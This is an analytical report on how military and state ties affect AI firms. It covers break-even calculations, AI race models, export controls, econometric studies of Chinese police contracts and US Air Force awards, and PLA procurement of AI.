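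Military work also takes engineers' time, since they may have to connect a model to existing defence systems, test it on military tasks and combine it with military hardware. Alan Hickey argues that general-purpose models cost much less to move from civilian to military tasks than narrower AI does, so military work should divert less effort than it did with earlier technologies. If the diversion were serious, a firm's commercial models would come out later or improve more slowly after it took on military work.

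A military contract can hurt an AI firm by driving away researchers who object to weapons work, and at the frontier a few people can matter a lot. If a senior researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic over a contract, OpenAI loses that person's work and a direct rival gains it. But military work also attracts some people, and a well-paid researcher can disapprove and stay, so petitions are poor evidence of harm. If a firm's net loss of senior staff did not rise after a controversial contract, the contract probably did little harm by driving people away.

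A government can also hurt a firm by delaying or stopping a release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competing AI firms, a firm profits from a capability only after a lag between its internal progress and its public products. A government that holds up a release lengthens this lag, so the firm earns nothing from a model it has already paid for while rivals catch up.

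It is unclear whether closer ties make a government more likely to stop a firm's release. Governments can restrict firms that have no contract with them, and a firm on good terms with officials may more easily talk them out of a ban. The power to stop a release would be a disadvantage of ties only if firms with closer ties faced more or longer delays than other firms in the same country.

### When a tie pays: a worked example

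Two of these effects, demand and foreign distrust, are easy to compare in money. A tie pays when

S × (1 + k) > F × d

where S is the extra revenue the firm gets from the state each year, k is the spillover (extra commercial revenue for each dollar of state revenue), F is the firm's foreign revenue, and d is the share of foreign revenue it loses through distrust. All the figures that follow are illustrative.

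Suppose a firm gets $100 million a year from the state, with no spillover, and has $5 billion of foreign revenue. If the tie drives away one in 50 foreign customers of equal size, the firm loses 2% of its foreign revenue, or $100 million, and breaks even.

The answer changes a lot with the spillover and with how much the firm sells abroad. For a firm with $10 billion of total revenue, of which $100 million comes from the state, the break-even losses are:

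| Foreign share of revenue | No spillover | $1 of spillover per state dollar | $3 of spillover per state dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($1 billion) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% ($5 billion) | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 80% ($8 billion) | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% |

A firm that sells mostly at home therefore risks little by taking the contract, while one that sells mostly abroad needs either a large spillover or very few foreign customers to leave. A small defence startup with $50 million of foreign revenue would still be $50 million better off if it lost every foreign customer. Spillovers can also be negative. If moving engineers to state work loses the firm 50 cents of commercial sales for each dollar the state pays, the break-even loss in the original example falls from 2% to 1%.

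The formula compares revenues, but firms care about profits. If the firm keeps as profit 20% of its state revenue and 50% of its foreign revenue, the contract in the original example earns $20 million and the foreign business earns $2.5 billion. The break-even loss is then only 0.8%. Timing matters too, because a contract can end after two years while the lost customers stay away longer.

S includes only the extra revenue from a state tie. For a firm deciding whether to accept an "any lawful use" clause, that is the revenue it would lose by refusing. If the Pentagon would have bought half as much under narrower terms, S is half the value of the contract. Similarly, d includes only the customers who leave because of this tie, not those who already distrusted the firm's country.

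The formula works poorly for sanctions. DeepSeek gives its models away, so it has less foreign revenue at risk than a firm that charges for access, but it still needs chips. The main risk for such a firm is losing a supply it cannot replace. Even a 1% annual chance of a sanction that would cost $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million a year, enough to offset the whole value of the contract in the example.

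### Who is racing in the formal models

Game theorists have modelled AI development as a race in which competitors can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The conclusions depend partly on whether the competitors are firms or governments.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI first. It then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

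When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1 (total safety), where e is the enmity between teams, n is the number of teams and µ is the importance of capability relative to safety. If µ = 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero.

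Armstrong and colleagues do not say whether a "team" is a company or a country. In their model, each team has one set of goals and the same enmity toward every rival, and no government backs it. A later paper, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), treats the teams as firms. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, and suggest thinking of a state's capability as the result of factors such as its GDP and military spending.

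In the original model, the side with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a lead only raises the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. Suppose state support gives one side a lead of 0.1, on a scale where going from no precautions to total safety lowers a side's score by 1. That side wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, so the support hardly matters, but about 73% of the time at a decisiveness of 10. A small advantage from state ties therefore matters more if one firm or country is likely to pull far ahead than if the contest is likely to be long and close.

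Analyses that treat states as the competitors assume that a government can turn its national resources into performance at the frontier. Whether China or the United States can do this is the hardest question about state ties, and people like Ding and Hsieh disagree about it. Treating firms as the competitors instead leaves out the government's orders and money.

The most realistic case may be a mixture. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in most of its role-playing games about AI competition, states raced by proxy through companies. The firm and the government then have different goals. OpenAI loses the same customers whether it falls behind Google or Alibaba, but the US government cares much more if it falls behind Alibaba. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if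 its rival had been Britain instead of Germany.

In the original model with two American and two Chinese firms, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, each firm sets its safety at 0.25 if it considers losing to any of the other three as bad as disaster. The chance of disaster is then 75%. If all four firms instead adopt their governments' goals, each is indifferent between winning and its compatriot winning, but still considers a foreign victory as bad as disaster. A third of the wins a firm could gain by reducing safety would come at its compatriot's expense, and its government does not count those as gains. Safety therefore rises to 0.375 and the chance of disaster falls to 62.5%.

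That is better for everyone, but not necessarily for the leading firm's competitive position. A government that does not mind which of its firms wins has good reason to make the leader share its techniques with the others. The tie could therefore improve the country's chances while destroying the leader's advantage over its domestic rivals, so a firm with its own goals would resist sharing.

Government goals can also make a race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. A firm whose owners cared mainly about profit might find that risk absurd. To predict whether closer ties would speed firms up or slow them down, the paper's model therefore needs a further assumption about how much each government fears losing. The model also leaves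 out customers, so it does not cover the effects of lost foreign trust.

### When outsiders cannot tell civilian from military work

The distinguishability argument, from the study of arms control, explains how one firm's military duties can affect other firms. A technology is distinguishable if outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, but a language model that sorts customer complaints looks much like one that sorts intercepted messages. Alan Hickey finds this problem at each stage of a model's development, because the same data, algorithms, chips and finished capabilities serve both purposes. Switching a model to military work takes little effort, which limits the diversion of a firm's engineers but also makes the firm's civilian work look suspicious.

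Technology alone doesn't explain how governments react, because they react differently to the same technology when different countries have it. Kot points out that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles the United States less than China's technological rise does. Kot therefore also considers how subordinate private firms are to the state and how closely the civilian and military economies are integrated. Where both subordination and integration are high, a foreign government has little reason to trust any particular firm's assurances.

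In this argument, a foreign government first tries to restrict only firms with known military links. But checking who finally uses a product is slow and expensive, and a restricted firm can set up a new company under another name. If officials come to think that such evasion is normal in a country, they stop trying to sort its firms and restrict the whole country. Kot uses this argument to explain why American export policy toward China moved from approving sales to civilian users toward the country-wide chip controls of October 2022.

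Extending the earlier example shows how this affects incentives. Suppose a country has five AI firms, each with $5 billion of foreign revenue, and one of them takes a $100 million military contract. Foreign customers can't tell the firms apart, so all five lose 1% of their foreign revenue, or $50 million each. The contractor still gains a net $50 million, but the other four lose a total of $200 million. If customers could tell the firms apart and the contractor bore the whole $250 million loss, it would turn the contract down.

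When foreign customers distrust every firm in a country, each firm also has less reason to refuse military work. DeepSeek would be subject to China's 2017 intelligence law even if it avoided all PLA work, so a foreign ministry worried about that law would stay away either way. Taking a PLA contract might then add almost no distrust, and by the break-even test DeepSeek should take it. An American firm with the same revenues might reasonably decline an equivalent military contract if foreign customers gave it credit for its independence.

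Kot relies on a single case, and hostility between the United States and China could explain both the suspicion of Chinese firms and the controls on them. Kot's own example from naval history supports this explanation. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted goods into those used only for war, those with both military and civilian uses, and those unlikely to be used in war. Governments abandoned these distinctions as soon as the First World War broke out, even though the goods had not become harder to tell apart. The US government also still lists Chinese companies individually, which would be pointless if it treated every Chinese firm as military. Kot's argument is most convincing for technologies such as advanced chips, where a mistake would do serious harm and checking is hard, and less so for ordinary sales of AI software.

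### American firms as arms of the state

The same reasoning applies to the United States. Kot cites research finding that American links between technology and security are larger and more mature than China's, and that American public and private institutions are more deeply mixed. By that measure, American firms should be harder to trust than Chinese ones. The American system may be less conspicuous because it grew gradually from the Second World War onward, while China built its system through a named national plan.

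Some Chinese observers associate American technology firms with state and military power. According to a study cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities with American state power after its AlphaGo system reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, although DeepMind was based in London and Go is not a military technology. Shi, who teaches at a Communist Party school, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as part of a "digital-military-industrial complex" and notes that in June 2025 the US Army made four technology leaders lieutenant colonels in its reserve. These appointments are relevant under Kot's criteria for judging a firm's closeness to the armed forces, which include the military background of its executives.

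After the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, Chinese commentators also applied a familiar American criticism to American firms, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to a company's models. The Atlantic Council notes that Beijing benefits from making American AI governance look chaotic, but thinks the commentary identifies a real contradiction. American firms advertise their independence as an advantage over Chinese firms, but that independence is worth less if the government can punish them for exercising it.

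No Chinese firm is known to have resisted its government as openly as Anthropic did. A foreign customer could take Anthropic's refusal as proof that American firms are independent, or could conclude the opposite because the government punished the company.

How much a firm suffers from suspicion of its state ties depends as much on who holds the suspicion as on whether it is fair. Anthropic already restricts Chinese firms' use of its models, so it loses few sales to distrust in Beijing, but it could lose many to distrust in Europe. In June 2026, *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (Euronews, 2026) reported on Western worries that Washington could switch off access to American AI. Later that month, Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). The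 Austrian government evidently wanted the company's models but distrusted the country they came from, which suggests that at least some foreign governments distinguish a firm from its state.

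## Statistical studies of state contracts, defence research and innovation

Economists have measured several of these effects, mostly in firms far smaller than OpenAI or Alibaba. The best studies cover Chinese face recognition companies that sell to the police and small American companies that apply for Air Force research money. Hundreds of firms in each group sought or received state support on different terms, so economists can compare them.

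### Police cameras and commercial software

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether Chinese face recognition firms produce more commercial software, such as systems that track shoppers in a store, after they gain access to police data. The economists identified 7,837 face recognition firms and matched them to a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Because Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the industry ministry, they could also count each firm's releases, which they sorted with a neural network into software for commercial customers, for the government and for general use.

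A police contract brings a firm money, prestige and contacts as well as data, so comparing firms that have one with firms that don't would not isolate the effect of the data. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms with "data-rich" police contracts to firms with "data-scarce" ones. A contract was data-rich if the police agency's prefecture (an administrative area below the province) had more surveillance cameras per person than the median when the agency signed it, and data-scarce otherwise. They then measured how much more a firm's output rose after its first police contract in the data-rich group than in the data-scarce group.

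Three years after the contract, firms in the data-rich group had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms in the data-scarce group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9), a gain of 20% on their output before the contract. The data-rich group also released 2.9 more government products, so the extra state work did not displace commercial work overall.

Commercial output rose a lot in both groups, by about 5.8 products after a data-scarce contract and 7.7 after a data-rich one. The additional data accounts for only about a quarter of the rise in the data-rich group. The rest could come from the money, the contacts, the smaller amount of data that even data-scarce police contracts provide, or growth that would have happened anyway. The study was not designed to separate these causes.

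The main worry is that better firms win the data-rich contracts, and to some extent they do. These firms were older on average and had released 27 products before their first contract, against 21 in the other group. But Beraja and colleagues compare each firm with its own past, which removes any fixed difference in quality, and the two groups' output was not diverging before the contracts. The result also held when they controlled for the contract's value, its tasks and local income, when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and for firms working outside their home province, where political connections should help less. A firm could still have won a data-rich contract just as its output was about to rise for other reasons, but this would have to happen often to explain the result.

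The study's measures are cruder than its comparison. Beraja and colleagues observed how many cameras the local authorities had bought, but not what data any firm received. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, although stricter sorting did not change the result. Counting releases also gives a minor retail tool the same weight as a product that transforms a company.

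### Do firms get to keep the data?

Police data can explain the result only if firms can reuse it. Cheng and Lim read several government contracts and doubt that they can. When the face recognition company Yitu supplied a system to Shanghai's railway police, it had to hand over everything it developed for the job, including the source code, and keep no copies. It also had to return the police's data and delete it from its own systems. Huawei accepted similar terms for a cloud service in Sichuan province, with a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it failed to return the data and destroy its copies. An Alibaba Cloud executive described AI firms in "smart city" projects as merely technical participants, with the government in charge of the data.

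Cheng and Lim think state contracts encourage innovation through funding and custom work rather than through the data firms keep. One Shanghai district wanted a management system that could process 96 video streams at once and search a database of a million faces. A company has to improve its software to meet such a specification, even if it deletes every image afterwards.

This is a good explanation of why output rises after police contracts in general. It is a weaker explanation of why output rises more in places with more cameras, since firms in both groups did custom work for the police and allowing for differences in their tasks did not change the result. The bidding also suggests that firms valued the data. More of them bid for the data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices. (They may have wanted a foothold in those prefectures for other reasons, of course.)

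Neither pair of claims is based on direct observation of what companies do on their own servers. Cheng and Lim discuss a handful of contracts, while face recognition firms were involved in more than 28,000 public security contracts in the period that Beraja and colleagues studied. Cheng and Lim also interviewed people in the industry and accept that informal data sharing may occur. The contracts may also leave a gap, because deleting images does not erase what engineers learned from working with them, and a company might keep improvements to software it owned before the job. Beraja and colleagues say they cannot distinguish from their evidence between firms that reuse data and firms that reuse algorithms trained on it.

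Firms most likely learned something they could sell elsewhere by working on large police systems, whether or not they kept the footage. Keeping footage has probably become harder since 2019, when the contracts in the statistical study end, because China's Data Security Law followed in 2021.

### Contracts that follow protests

A related study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why the police in China buy face recognition by linking their purchases to records of local political unrest. Purchases rose in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Something else, such as a local boom, might cause both unrest and purchases, so the economists also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection to police budgets. The results were similar. The purchases also seemed to reduce unrest, since weather that usually brings people onto the streets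 led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology.

Firms benefited from this demand. Two years after receiving a first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. This figure is much larger than the 1.9 products in the camera study because it includes government software and measures the whole rise after a contract, not the gap between two kinds of police contract. Firms also released more commercial software. To check whether local politics explained the increase, Beraja and colleagues compared the police contracts with contracts from other government bodies in the same places. The police contracts led to more commercial software than the other contracts did.

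The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the contracts pushed firms to the technological frontier. That seems a bit generous, since a company can also win foreign customers with low prices or its government's backing, and the researchers describe most of the new products as small inventions. Still, the exports are evidence against the idea that police work makes a firm's products useless to anyone else.

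Beraja and colleagues found no sign that contractors gained at their rivals' expense. Firms without contracts released no less software when they were based in the same places as contractors, and may have released slightly more. The contracts may therefore have strengthened the Chinese industry as a whole while giving each contractor a smaller lead over its neighbours than one would infer from its output alone.

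### The state as venture capitalist

Chinese governments spend much more on shares in AI firms than on AI products. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced $912 billion of investment by 1,863 government funds over the decade to mid-2023. About 23% of it went to AI firms. That is about $210 billion, or $21 billion a year, nearly four times the $5.6 billion a year that Chinese governments spend on buying AI. However, the definition of an AI firm is very loose. It is based on official business registrations and covers 1.4 million companies, so most of the money probably went to firms far from the frontier.

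Beraja and colleagues found that government funds chose firms that looked weaker than those private funds chose, having released fewer major AI products beforehand. After the investment, the state-backed firms increased their software output faster than the privately backed ones. But the same increase in output is a higher growth rate for a firm that starts small. A firm that goes from two products to four has doubled its output, while one that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by only half despite adding five times as many products. The faster growth therefore doesn't by itself show that officials are good at finding neglected talent, or that state money helps more. Beraja and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that the investment caused the growth.

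State investment may also attract private money. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, 71% of AI firms with both government and private investors received government money first. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund. This suggests that private investors care more about the government's choice than about the cash, perhaps because the choice signals political support. The 71% figure may instead reflect government funds investing at an earlier stage, whether or not private investors follow their lead. Stanford SCCEI considers it unclear whether the resulting innovation justifies the expense.

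Comparing state and private investors is also getting harder. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, found that government fundraising and deals have grown rapidly since 2014 and that their growth rates gradually overtook those of private funds. A partner at an investment firm said in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* that state-linked investors provided 41% of the money in yuan-denominated funds in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. Many "private" investments in Chinese AI therefore contain state money, and a study that treats them as purely private will tend to understate the effect of state money.

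### Open and narrow calls at the US Air Force

The clearest causal evidence comes from the United States, where the Air Force ranks small companies that apply for research money. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of competition that the Air Force has run side by side since 2018. In a conventional call, the Air Force requests something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an open call, companies can propose any technology they think the Air Force might need.

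The Air Force selects winners the same way for both. Evaluators independently score each proposal's technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force adds up the scores and funds the best proposals until the money runs out. Suppose there is enough for 20 awards. The companies ranked 20th and 21st are probably very similar, but only one of them gets an award. If companies that narrowly win later do much better than those that narrowly lose, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

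The method fails if someone can move a favoured company above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no sign of this. Companies did not bunch just above the cutoff, and those just above it resembled those just below it in age, size, earlier patents and other characteristics. Their main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. They followed these companies until early 2023.

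Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a later military contract outside the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme by 11 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 9. Winning a conventional award had none of these effects. It may have made companies more likely to win further SBIR awards, though the statistical evidence for that is weak. Officials worry about companies that depend on such awards, which they call "SBIR mills".

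The size of the awards cannot explain the difference, because open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine months. Howell and colleagues think an open award helps a company find a military use for something it is already developing and show investors that a very large customer is interested. The defence company Anduril got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Few winners will do nearly as well, but investors need only a few such successes.

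Open calls also attracted different companies, younger and more often based in places like Silicon Valley. To test whether these companies were simply better at using an award, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional call before applying to an open one. Among them, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for company characteristics, so that result may depend more on who applies. They also found that broader conventional calls produced more patents than narrow ones.

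Jason Rathje, a co-author, worked for the Air Force, and the findings favour a reform it was promoting. But the ranking gives researchers little room to adjust the result, and the same method shows that the Air Force's older programme achieved almost nothing by these measures. The bigger limitation is that the estimates are imprecise, so the true effect on military contracts could be much smaller or larger than 11 points.

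The evidence on large defence contractors is less rigorous. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, an article by the same researchers, measures innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite often. By this measure, the big American contractors were about 15% more innovative than similar firms in 1976 but 15% to 40% less innovative in 2019. Decades of dependence on one customer may have made them less innovative. They also merged heavily over the same period, and the patent data cannot show which mattered more.

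### Does defence research crowd out private research?

Government research funding can increase private research spending if firms build on the state-funded work, or reduce it if the state hires scientists whom firms would otherwise have employed. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that a 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research there.

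Governments may give more to industries that are already growing, which would produce the same pattern even if the funding had no effect. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in the published version of *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, address this with predicted changes in defence research funding. If a country raises its whole defence research budget because of a war, its aerospace industry gets more money mainly because it always gets a large share, not because its prospects have improved. Such changes come closer to an experiment. The data cover industries in OECD countries (mostly rich economies) and individual firms in France.

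The amount of private money these percentages represent depends on how much firms already spend on research. Suppose the state funds $1 billion of an industry's research and firms fund $4 billion. A 10% increase in state funding costs $100 million and brings in $200 million to $240 million more from firms. If firms fund only $1 billion, the same $100 million brings in $50 million to $60 million.

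Moretti and colleagues found that the additional private research spending raised productivity, which it would not have done if it had only raised the salaries of the same scientists. They also found that government funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. If American defence money strengthens an American firm but also prompts its foreign rivals to do more research, the firm may gain little advantage over them.

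### What kind of state demand helps

| State support | Compared with | Result | Confidence about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police contract with many cameras | Police contract with few | 1.9 more commercial products in three years | Fairly high |
| Police contract after local unrest | The firm's earlier output; other state contracts in the same places | About 10 more products of all kinds in two years | Fairly high |
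| Chinese government venture capital | Private venture capital | Faster growth from a lower starting point | Low |
| Open Air Force award | Near-losers | Chance of a later military contract up 11 points, of venture capital up 12, of a patent up 9 | High |
| Conventional Air Force award | Near-losers | No gain, except perhaps more awards of the same kind | High |
| Government research funding, including defence | Industries and firms with different funding changes | 5–6% more private research for each 10% rise | Fairly high |

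Suppliers to Chinese police forces and local governments went on to release more commercial software, even though these buyers often specify exactly what they want, as in the tender for 96 video streams. This complicates the conclusion, suggested by the Air Force results, that governments should let firms choose what to build.

A better explanation may be whether other customers want roughly the same product. Shops and airports can use face recognition, but few civilians need a substitute for the silver paint on a fighter jet. An open call lets companies choose products that both military and civilian customers want, although a narrow call could have the same effect if the military happened to want something widely useful. Consistent with this, Howell and colleagues found that open awards did more for companies outside the aerospace and defence sector, raising their chance of a later military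 contract by 16 percentage points, compared with 9 in the corresponding full sample. But nobody has tested the explanation across both countries, and the American and Chinese studies measure different things.

The gains do not seem to go mainly to young or small companies. When Howell and colleagues split the applicants by age and size, the effects on military contracts and highly original patents came from the older companies. Beraja and colleagues found gains of similar size in stronger and weaker firms, as measured by age, capital, outside funding and earlier software. But "older" in the Air Force study means more than about four years old, and half of the applicants had five employees or fewer, so the split provides little evidence about very large firms.

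Long dependence on the state carries risk. SenseTime, one of China's best-known face recognition companies, reported that its revenue fell about 11% in 2023. Cheng and Lim attribute the fall to shrinking income from smart city projects and unpaid public contracts. By then SenseTime was moving into generative AI.

### From face recognition to language models

The Pentagon's purchases from OpenAI and Google resemble open Air Force awards in that the companies are adapting products they already sell to civilians. By the reasoning above, such work should divert them less than a contract for a purely military system. But open awards probably helped companies largely by reassuring investors and introducing the companies to military buyers. A $50,000 award can do that for a company with five employees, but OpenAI's investors don't need the reassurance. The signal might matter more for a younger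 Chinese developer such as Moonshot, because state investment could indicate that officials are unlikely to turn against it.

Police data is even less likely to matter, because street video is of little use for teaching a model to write or program. Cheng and Lim note that DeepSeek reports training on public web pages and datasets. This does not rule out state data, since a company would not necessarily disclose a confidential source. Camera footage could also be more valuable for AI that interprets video or controls robots. For language models, the most useful thing a government could provide may be records of officials using a model on difficult work, if the contract let the developer train on them.

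The advantage companies gained from police contracts seems to have been fairly specific to the products the police wanted. If it had extended to AI broadly, one would expect the face recognition firms to have done well when the industry turned to language models, but none of the seven leading Chinese developers that CNAS names began as a face recognition company. The skills did spread to some extent, since MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, used to work at SenseTime.

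The results of Moretti and colleagues apply poorly to frontier developers for a different reason, which is that these companies spend so much of their own money on research. Take a developer that spends $20 billion a year on research and receives $200 million in research funding from the state. If the 5% figure applied, a 10% increase in state funding, or $20 million, would lead the company to spend an additional $1 billion, which is implausible. The estimate comes from industries and firms where public money made up a larger share of research funding, and it should not be applied where that share is tiny. Crowding out is also a bigger danger at the frontier if chips are scarce, because a developer that assigns chips to a military project cannot quickly buy more.

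There are too few frontier firms to repeat the camera study with them. Beraja and colleagues had 387 firms in one group and 532 in the other. With six firms in each group and the same variation between firms, the confidence interval around their estimate of 1.9 products would run from about −7 to +11. Product counts would also be a poor measure, since a frontier developer's position may depend on a single model. Detailed comparisons of one firm before and after an event, such as Anthropic's exclusion, will often be more informative, though they have their own problems.

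The Chinese studies probably also overstate how much firms benefited from police work in the long run. In October 2019 the US government put Yitu, SenseTime and Megvii, another face recognition company, on the Entity List for their part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The contracts in the camera study end that year, so its estimates mostly capture what firms gained from police work before it led to American sanctions.

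## Procurement records of AI supplied to the Chinese and American militaries

Procurement records are the best public evidence of whether frontier AI firms supply their own militaries. OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreements with the Pentagon, and Anthropic had one until a dispute between them in 2026. China's PLA uses models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but there is little public evidence that either company sells to it. The known military contracts are worth little compared with what the leading firms earn from other customers, with the possible exception of xAI.

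### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Georgetown's CSET produced the fullest study of Chinese purchases, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They sorted a larger set of notices by keyword and separately with an OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

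Their definition of "AI-related" includes drones, virtual reality, data labelling and any hardware that may run AI, and the keywords include "server", "data" and "simulation". The totals therefore cover far more than language models.

Of these notices, 2,090 gave a price. The prices add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. Purchases did grow. Between May and December 2024 the PLA published 1,249 of these notices, 20% more than in the same months of 2023. (The paper says 16%, but its own counts imply 20%.)

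1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won at least two, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies.

| Type of repeat winner | Organisations | Contracts won | Total value | Average value | Share of bids won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
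| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

(The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their average price and the share of notices without one.)

Nontraditional vendors, which report no state ownership, made up over 70% of the repeat winners and won the most contracts. But state-owned enterprises received 63% of the money that went to repeat winners. The defence electronics conglomerate CETC won 90 contracts, and 11 of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

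The true split could be quite different, because the study did not classify organisations that won only once, which received about $148 million. Nontraditional vendors' share of all the money would be 19% if none of these organisations were nontraditional and 47% if all of them were.

McFaul and colleagues think the similar success rates challenge the notion that state-owned enterprises face little competition for military contracts, but the rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders, so a vendor that came fourth isn't counted as losing. The rates also cover only organisations that won at least twice, which excludes a startup that won once in ten bids, as well as the more than half of the 3,789 bidders that never won. Private firms could therefore be losing much more often than state-owned ones.

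### What "nontraditional" means

The most successful nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. It was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, the partly state-owned speech-recognition company. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in the subsidiary in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners afterwards. McFaul and colleagues count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it does not describe itself as state-owned.

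Another example is Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts and sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments soon invested heavily. The company is new and competes with the old conglomerates, but it is hardly independent of the state. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden state ties.

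None of the vendors described is one of the seven leading AI developers that CNAS names. Most nontraditional vendors are small and fairly young, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. The closest link to the frontier is Tsinghua University, which won seven contracts and is where Moonshot and Zhipu began.

Small vendors have reasons to bid even when a contract pays little. A company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for unpublished ones, where margins can be higher than in civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also get subsidies and a better reputation. If these benefits are large, PLA work is worth more to a small firm than the contract price, though a company as well known as Alibaba would gain less from them.

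The pattern is consistent with military-civil fusion, but McFaul and colleagues do not attribute it to the policy. China's private technology sector grew enormously over the same years, and the PLA might have turned to it for drones and software without any special policy. The data start in 2023, long after the reforms began, so they do not allow a comparison with purchases before the reforms. They also exclude classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues say the public notices may not be representative.

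### What the PLA asks for

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, in which the PLA described what it wanted before choosing a supplier. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a tool to collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages for use in deepfakes.

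Most of the PLA's requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. They also think it describes sensitive needs openly to reach commercial companies outside the usual defence industry.

Many Chinese military procurement requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it could not have bid for those contracts in 2024, although an older company could have bid with a DeepSeek model. Many of the projects are also too small to attract leading developers. A three-month prototype for a few hundred thousand dollars suits a small contractor, but DeepSeek or Alibaba would have little commercial reason to assign engineers to it. Their absence from the list of known winners is therefore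 weak evidence that they object to military work.

Requests are also poor evidence of what the PLA uses. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything that worked. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a completion rate, because the requests include early statements of intent and the PLA may not publish every award. Other researchers will struggle to check the findings, since the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

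### DeepSeek and Qwen in PLA tenders

Both Georgetown datasets end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. The review found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* gives a higher count, with dozens of procurement documents over six months calling for DeepSeek-based tools. A fellow at Jamestown, a Washington think tank, reviewed several hundred tenders, but Reuters could not verify all of them. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that, according to Jamestown, the PLA's procurement platform posts every day.

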